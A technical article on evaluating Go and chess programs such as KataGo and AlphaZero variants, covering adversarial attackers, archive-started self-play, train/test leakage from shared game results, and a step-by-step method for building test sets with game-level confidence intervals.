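The newest KataGo network in these tests is from May 2024, and there appear to be no published attacks on networks from 2025 or 2026. KataGo has since added support for transformers, so results for older networks may not apply to the newest ones.

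### Fixed positions and trained opponents

The May 2023 network had learned to beat the original attacker, so it would probably have scored very well on positions from that attacker's games. However, the retrained attacker won 47% of games against it at 4,096 visits. A good score on positions from known attacks shows that the program now handles those positions, but a new attack is needed to measure how easily an opponent can find others that it doesn't handle.

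Testing KataGo on fixed positions takes much less compute than playing games against an attacker. Searching 1,000 positions with 4,096 visits each takes about 4 million visits, while playing 1,000 games against an existing attacker takes around 700 million, if KataGo makes about 175 moves per game. Training a new attacker takes far more compute still. The 1,155 GPU-days of retraining would take a single V100 more than three years.

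A fixed set of positions suits comparisons between networks because it takes little compute to run and stays the same. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) uses positions from 24 published attack games to compare a convolutional network with one that also contains transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues report that the mixed network was more robust but still vulnerable. The set contains only 24 games from one attacker, so it can't show how either network would handle other kinds of rings.

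A position test can also show whether a program detects the danger or only happens to avoid it. One early KataGo network lost fewer games to the later attackers than much stronger networks did. Wang and colleagues suspect that it makes more defensive moves when it is ahead, including unnecessary ones, and that some of these happen to save the ring. Accidental saves count as success in a match, but a tester can give the program a position with an endangered ring and see whether it finds the move that saves it.

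That requires a reference answer, which is harder to get here than for the endgame puzzles that Husna and Müller checked with an exact solver. KataGo can't supply it, since it chose losing moves in some of these positions even with a billion visits. Wang and colleagues relied on their expert, who chose positions where the right and wrong moves were clear. This makes the answers more trustworthy but leaves out positions where the danger is harder to judge.

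A fixed set of test positions can expose weaknesses that no attacker has learned to use. Wang and colleagues built a board by hand on which Black wins if it answers every threat to cut its groups apart. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The position is unlike anything in a real game, so a trained attacker might never produce it.

A trained attacker usually finds one effective trick and repeats it, so its games can cover fewer kinds of weakness than a varied set of positions. It may also lose old skills as it learns new ones. After one attacker was retrained against the May 2023 network, its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97.3% to 55.8%. A tester who keeps only the newest attacker could miss the return of an old weakness.

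Failing to find an attack is weak evidence of safety. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers trained against the fifth, sixth and eighth versions did poorly, which made those versions look robust. The final attacker beat all three versions, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had become stuck during training.

There may be an option between the two that requires less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations where a program fails, without training an opponent. No one has yet shown what it can find in Go, and any situations it finds must still be checked to see whether an opponent can reach them.

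The compute needed for a successful attack also measures how hard a program is to exploit, and a fixed set of test positions can't provide that measurement. Before KataGo trained on rings, the original attacker won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days of training and 94% after 1,206. Against the May 2023 network, another 1,155 GPU-days brought the win rate only to 47%. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that reaching 90% would take about 10,000 GPU-days. By this measure, the added positions made KataGo considerably harder to exploit but did not remove the weakness.

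## Recorded positions as starting points for training, and as tests

KataGo became harder to exploit after Wu started a small share of its training games from positions with cyclic groups. Developers can also take starting positions from a program's own earlier games. Both methods change which positions appear in later records and which of those positions can still test the program on something new.

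### Starting games from an archive

Trudeau and Bowling built Go-Exploit, a version of AlphaZero that begins many of its training games partway through. Each game starts from the usual opening position with a set probability, and otherwise from a position drawn at random from an archive of earlier positions. The archive can contain several copies of a position, so common positions come up more often.

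The program samples the first few moves of each game, wherever the game starts. Because some games start in the middle or late stages, it samples moves there too, unlike ordinary AlphaZero.

The archive can hold positions the program played or positions that occurred in its search. Suppose a search examines three moves and the program plays the first. The board after that move goes into the game record. The boards after the other two moves, and after the replies the search tried, exist only in the search tree. Two variants of Go-Exploit archive only played positions, and two archive every unfinished position from the search trees of complete games.

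The variants also differ in which positions they keep. Among those that store played positions, one keeps all of them and another keeps only the most recent. Search trees produce far more positions, so one variant that stores these keeps a random sample and another, GESC, keeps the most recent.

Trudeau and Bowling counted the distinct positions that each program played at each depth, averaged over 30 training runs. All four variants reached more distinct positions in total than AlphaZero, with most of the gain deep in the game. AlphaZero reached more near the start, because all its games pass through the opening. Its count fell with depth in Connect Four as games ended, but stayed fairly level in 9×9 Go, where few games end early. The paper shows these counts only as curves, so the size of the variants' gain is hard to state.

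Games that start partway through are also shorter, so the program finishes more of them, and each finished game gives the network one new result to learn from. In Connect Four, AlphaZero completed an average of 147 games per training step and each Go-Exploit variant more than 323. In 9×9 Go, the figures were 75 and more than 147. By the end of training, the GESC variant scored 63% against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 65% in 9×9 Go.

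### Value errors on played and searched positions

To compare the networks' values, Trudeau and Bowling used the final networks to play 500 games from the usual starting position. For each position played, they calculated the error between the network's value and the game's result. A position that occurred only in search has no recorded result, so they had the program play the game out from there. The table shows the average errors.

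| Program | Archive | Connect Four, played | Connect Four, search | 9×9 Go, played | 9×9 Go, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None | 0.196 | 0.161 | 0.293 | 0.244 |
| GEVE | All played positions | 0.161 | 0.136 | 0.227 | 0.179 |
| GEVC | Recent played positions | 0.164 | 0.116 | 0.223 | 0.166 |
| GESR | Sample of search positions | 0.170 | 0.127 | 0.214 | 0.165 |
| GESC | Recent search positions | 0.151 | 0.108 | 0.241 | 0.172 |

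Every program has a lower error on search positions, which is surprising because search often examines strange moves. A footnote in the paper explains that the program played on from these positions without root noise or sampled moves, which made the results of those games more predictable. Because the reference results for the two kinds of position were produced differently, the table can't show which kind is harder to judge.

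Random moves can account for much of an error of this size. Suppose that the side to move wins a fraction p of the games from a position and there are no draws. The best possible value is then 2p − 1, and its average squared error is

4p(1 − p)

At p = 0.95 this comes to 0.19, almost the same as AlphaZero's 0.196 in Connect Four. A network could perfectly predict every chance of winning and still have an error this large.

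Some Go-Exploit variants sampled fewer moves or used less noise than AlphaZero, which would make their games easier to predict. But GESC in Connect Four and GESR in 9×9 Go had the same settings as AlphaZero, and their errors on played positions were still 23% and 27% lower, respectively. These two comparisons are the best evidence in the table that starting games from an archive improves the network's predictions.

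The errors still measure how well each network predicts its own program's results, not the true values of the positions. If a program always loses a certain won position and its network predicts the loss, the error is 0 against the program's own games but would be 4 against a solver. The programs also played different positions. For Connect Four, a tester could avoid both problems by using a solver to score all five programs on the same positions, as Boige and colleagues did in their comparison.

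### Other ways to change what the records contain

KataGo also varies how its training games develop. According to Trudeau and Bowling, it samples the first few moves from the network's policy, without search. Sometimes it returns to a position from a game and plays a different move. It also branches from early positions by picking several random moves and playing the one with the highest value. When Trudeau and Bowling added these methods to AlphaZero in Connect Four, it learned slightly faster, but not as fast as GESC.

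KataGo has also trained on positions from outside its own games. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the technology blog of the trading firm Jane Street, describes a week of training a strong existing network on Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a Go problem that all programs of the time failed. About 70% of the run's self-play games started from positions in the problem, so a tester who sampled evenly from that week's records would get mostly variations on that problem.

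Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) made much lighter use of starting positions in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, where they retrained a Leela Chess Zero network to play better without search. They ran 1,024 games at once and first advanced each by between 0 and 60 moves with the original network, so that the games started at different stages. When one ended, the next began from the normal starting position.

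*Search-contempt* changes the search rather than the starting position. Ordinary tree search keeps shifting its visits towards the opponent's best replies. The modified search stops doing this once a position with the opponent to move has received a set number of visits. It then keeps choosing replies in the proportions reached by that point, even if one of them turns out to be a mistake. If the limit is five and three of the first five visits went to a bad reply, that reply will get about 60% of the later visits too, so the search overrates moves that set a trap.

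In self-play, both sides are the same program, so the search leads towards positions that the program misjudges. In the example from the first section, the network's value for White is 0.004, while the paper gives the position's objective value as −0.82. The value error, which is the square of the difference, is about 0.68. After one more move, the network's value is −0.34, which begins to reflect White's disadvantage.

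With ordinary search and a low temperature, self-play at 1,000 visits per move produced about one decisive game for every 20 draws. Either a higher temperature or a limit of five visits in the modified search raised this to about 1.4 decisive games per draw. When these two settings played each other, the modified search won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17, an advantage of about 70 Elo points (95% confidence interval roughly 20 to 120). The modified search therefore seems to add variety with less loss of quality than a higher temperature.

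The evidence about the positions themselves is weaker. *Search-contempt* estimates that interesting positions are 20 to 30 times as common in these games, but the estimate comes from a quick look through them. The paper also predicts large savings in training, but doesn't train a network to check. More practically, it suggests that testers collect positions that the program misjudges with few visits and judges correctly with many. These would make good puzzles, but they couldn't give a failure rate, because they are selected by the program's errors.

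Braun starts about half of his chess program's games from archived positions and the rest after up to eight random plies. A position enters the archive only if:

- its original game lasted at least 15 more plies;
- its value after search is between −0.8 and 0.8;
- two or three leading moves together received 85% of the visits.

In the new game, the program then plays a move it has not yet tried from that position. The system picks 30% of these starting positions with equal probability, and the rest with probability proportional to the square root of how much search changed the network's value estimate. Among the rest, a position with a change of 0.36 is three times as likely to be picked as one with a change of 0.04, although its change is nine times as large.

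Braun did not measure how much the archive adds to playing strength. The archive probably skews the game records toward difficult positions, since about 1.6 million of the run's 3.25 million games began from contested positions that were often hard to judge by search. A tester who wants to know how often the program errs in ordinary play should leave these games out.

### Positions the program has practised

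Once a program has trained from a position, a good answer there may reflect practice on that exact position, so it no longer shows that the program can handle an unfamiliar one. Igo Hatsuyoron 120 could test what KataGo had learned from ordinary games until the special training began, but after that it could test only whether the training had worked. The same applies to every archived starting position and to the attack positions that Wu added, so a tester needs the list of starting positions as well as the games.

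Practice can also raise a program's score on new positions of the same kind without making it stronger. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their network only on chess puzzles. Its accuracy on a suite of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, the largest gain in the study. But this version was about 258 Elo points weaker than the original network and lost 730 of 1,000 games against it.

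Because of restarts and branches, two games in the record can share their first 40 moves. If one goes into the training set and the other into the test set, the shared positions are in both. The tester should therefore put a game and all the games that branched from it in the same set.

In Braun's system, each self-play worker keeps its own archive, so a tester could separate the families by assigning all of a worker's games to either the training set or the test set. A shared archive makes this harder. Over a long run, the families can grow until most games belong to a few of them, and it may then be simpler to generate new test games from the usual starting position.

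### One result for a whole game

Even without restarts, a tester can't safely divide the positions of one game between training and test. Neighbouring positions in Go usually differ by a single stone, and all the positions in a game share one result. If a tester puts a random 10% of all positions in the test set, the chance that both neighbours of a test position are also in the test set is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Nearly every test position therefore has a near-identical position with the same result in the training set.

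Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how such copies affected the value network of the original AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-size Go without a handicap. They first trained the network on complete human games from KGS, then on only one position from each self-play game. The table shows the network's mean squared error in predicting the results of the games.

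| Training data | Error on training set | Error on test set |
|---|---|---|
| Complete human games | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| One position from each of 30 million self-play games | 0.226 | 0.234 |

When the network was trained on complete games, its error was almost twice as high on the test set as on the training set. Silver and colleagues conclude that it had memorised the results of games instead of learning to judge new positions. Training on one position per game shrank the gap between the two errors from 0.18 to 0.008.

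This could happen because all the positions from one game share a single result. AlphaGo's policy network trained on 30 million positions from the same Go server. If the value network used a collection of that size, and a game has about 200 positions, it had only about 150,000 results to learn from. The self-play set also had 30 million positions, but each came from a different game, so it had 30 million results. Recognising a game from training could therefore help the network with the server positions, but not with the self-play positions.

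However, Silver and colleagues changed several things at once. The second set came from a program instead of people and contained far more games. The two test errors also appear to come from different kinds of game, so the fall from 0.37 to 0.234 doesn't measure progress on the same positions. The gap between training and test error within each row is better evidence of memorisation. Training another network on complete self-play games would have shown how much of the improvement came from taking one position per game.

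The result also shows why the split matters. If the tester had divided the human positions at random, the test error might have been close to 0.19. The network would have looked much better than it was, and the tester could not have detected the problem from the score.

### Drawing a test set from self-play records

The steps below are for testing how well a program handles positions from its own play. They also work for testing several programs, with records from each.

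1. **Choose the player and the stage of training.** The best source is usually a set of new games by the final network, because it can't have trained on games that it played after training ended. The settings should match those that people will use.

Games at match settings tend to repeat, so they need varied openings. In one low-temperature experiment in *Search-contempt*, the 100 games were not all different until move 30. Braun used 50 eight-move openings and had the program play each one from both sides. If only training records are available, the tester should use games from the last stage and find out which of them the network learned from. The tester should also report the network, search budget, temperature and starting positions.

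2. **Split the games before choosing any positions.** Each family of related games goes entirely into training or entirely into the test. If the tester also needs positions for choosing settings, these should come from a third group of games. Miłosz and colleagues used 10,000 puzzles to choose their training settings and reported their main results on two larger suites. The best of many settings owes part of its score to luck, and a fresh set of positions removes much of that advantage.

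3. **Remove duplicates and mirror images.** The tester should first count how often each position occurs, because the next step needs those counts. A Go board has eight versions under rotation and reflection, and a Connect Four board has two. A program can generate all the versions of a position and keep whichever comes first in a fixed order, so that mirror images become identical.

Swapping the colours can also create a duplicate. Braun's chess network has no input that marks which side is White, so a position and its colour-swapped version produce the same input. This doesn't apply directly to Go with komi.

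Duplicate checks should use a looser definition of a match between the training and test sets than within the test set. A network may reproduce an answer it learned from the same board with a different move history, so the tester should remove any test position whose board also occurs in training. Within the test set, two chess positions with the same board but different castling rights can have different right answers, so both can stay.

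Removing every board that occurs in training from the test set will remove most common openings. This suits a test of generalisation, but a test of ordinary play should keep those openings and report errors on them separately.

4. **Balance the positions by phase and frequency.** The tester can divide the positions into opening, middle and end, and each phase into common and rare positions. Each game should contribute one position, chosen at random within its phase. Taking the same move number from every game is a mistake, because it always leaves the same side to move. Braun made this mistake in a data set for training smaller networks.

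   To estimate the error rate in ordinary play, the tester then weights each phase by its share of recorded positions. Suppose that a program errs in 2% of openings, 12% of middle positions and 6% of endings. The plain average is 6.7%. If these phases make up 20%, 50% and 30% of recorded positions, the error rate in play is

   0.2 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% + 0.3 × 6% = 8.2%

The tester should also correct for game length. If the test uses one position per game, a position from a short game is more likely to be selected than one from a long game. Weighting each answer by the number of positions that could have been selected from the same phase of that game removes this bias.

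5. **Get the reference answer from somewhere other than the target.** A solver or an endgame table is best. Where neither exists, the tester can use a different program with a much larger search budget and ask strong players to check a sample of the answers. The score should depend on how much value the chosen move loses.

The recorded result is a poor substitute, and sometimes it isn't the game's real result. In the worst period of one of Braun's earlier runs, 27% to 32% of games reached the move limit. The system recorded the program's own estimate as the result of those games, which supplied 36% to 38% of the stored positions. Resignations can also be wrong, so Braun plays a random 20% of games without resignation to check how often a resigning player would have drawn or won. These games are the safest to use when a test needs actual results.

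6. **Calculate the confidence interval by game.** Suppose that a test has 50 positions from each of 200 games and the program errs in 10% of them. If all 10,000 answers were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±0.6 percentage points. But errors in the same game tend to occur together. With m positions per game and a correlation of ρ between errors in the same game, the variance grows by a factor of

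   1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The interval widens to about ±1.9 points, the same as for 926 independent positions. A test with a fifth as many positions, one from each of 2,000 games, would be more precise, at ±1.3 points.

The tester doesn't need to know ρ if a computer can resample the games. The computer draws 200 games at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and calculates the error rate for all their positions. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the error rates gives the interval. Braun uses this method for match results, resampling pairs of games that share an opening. For a test with restarted games, the computer should resample whole families. To compare two programs on the same positions, it should calculate the difference between their error rates in every resample, because a hard game is likely to raise both rates.
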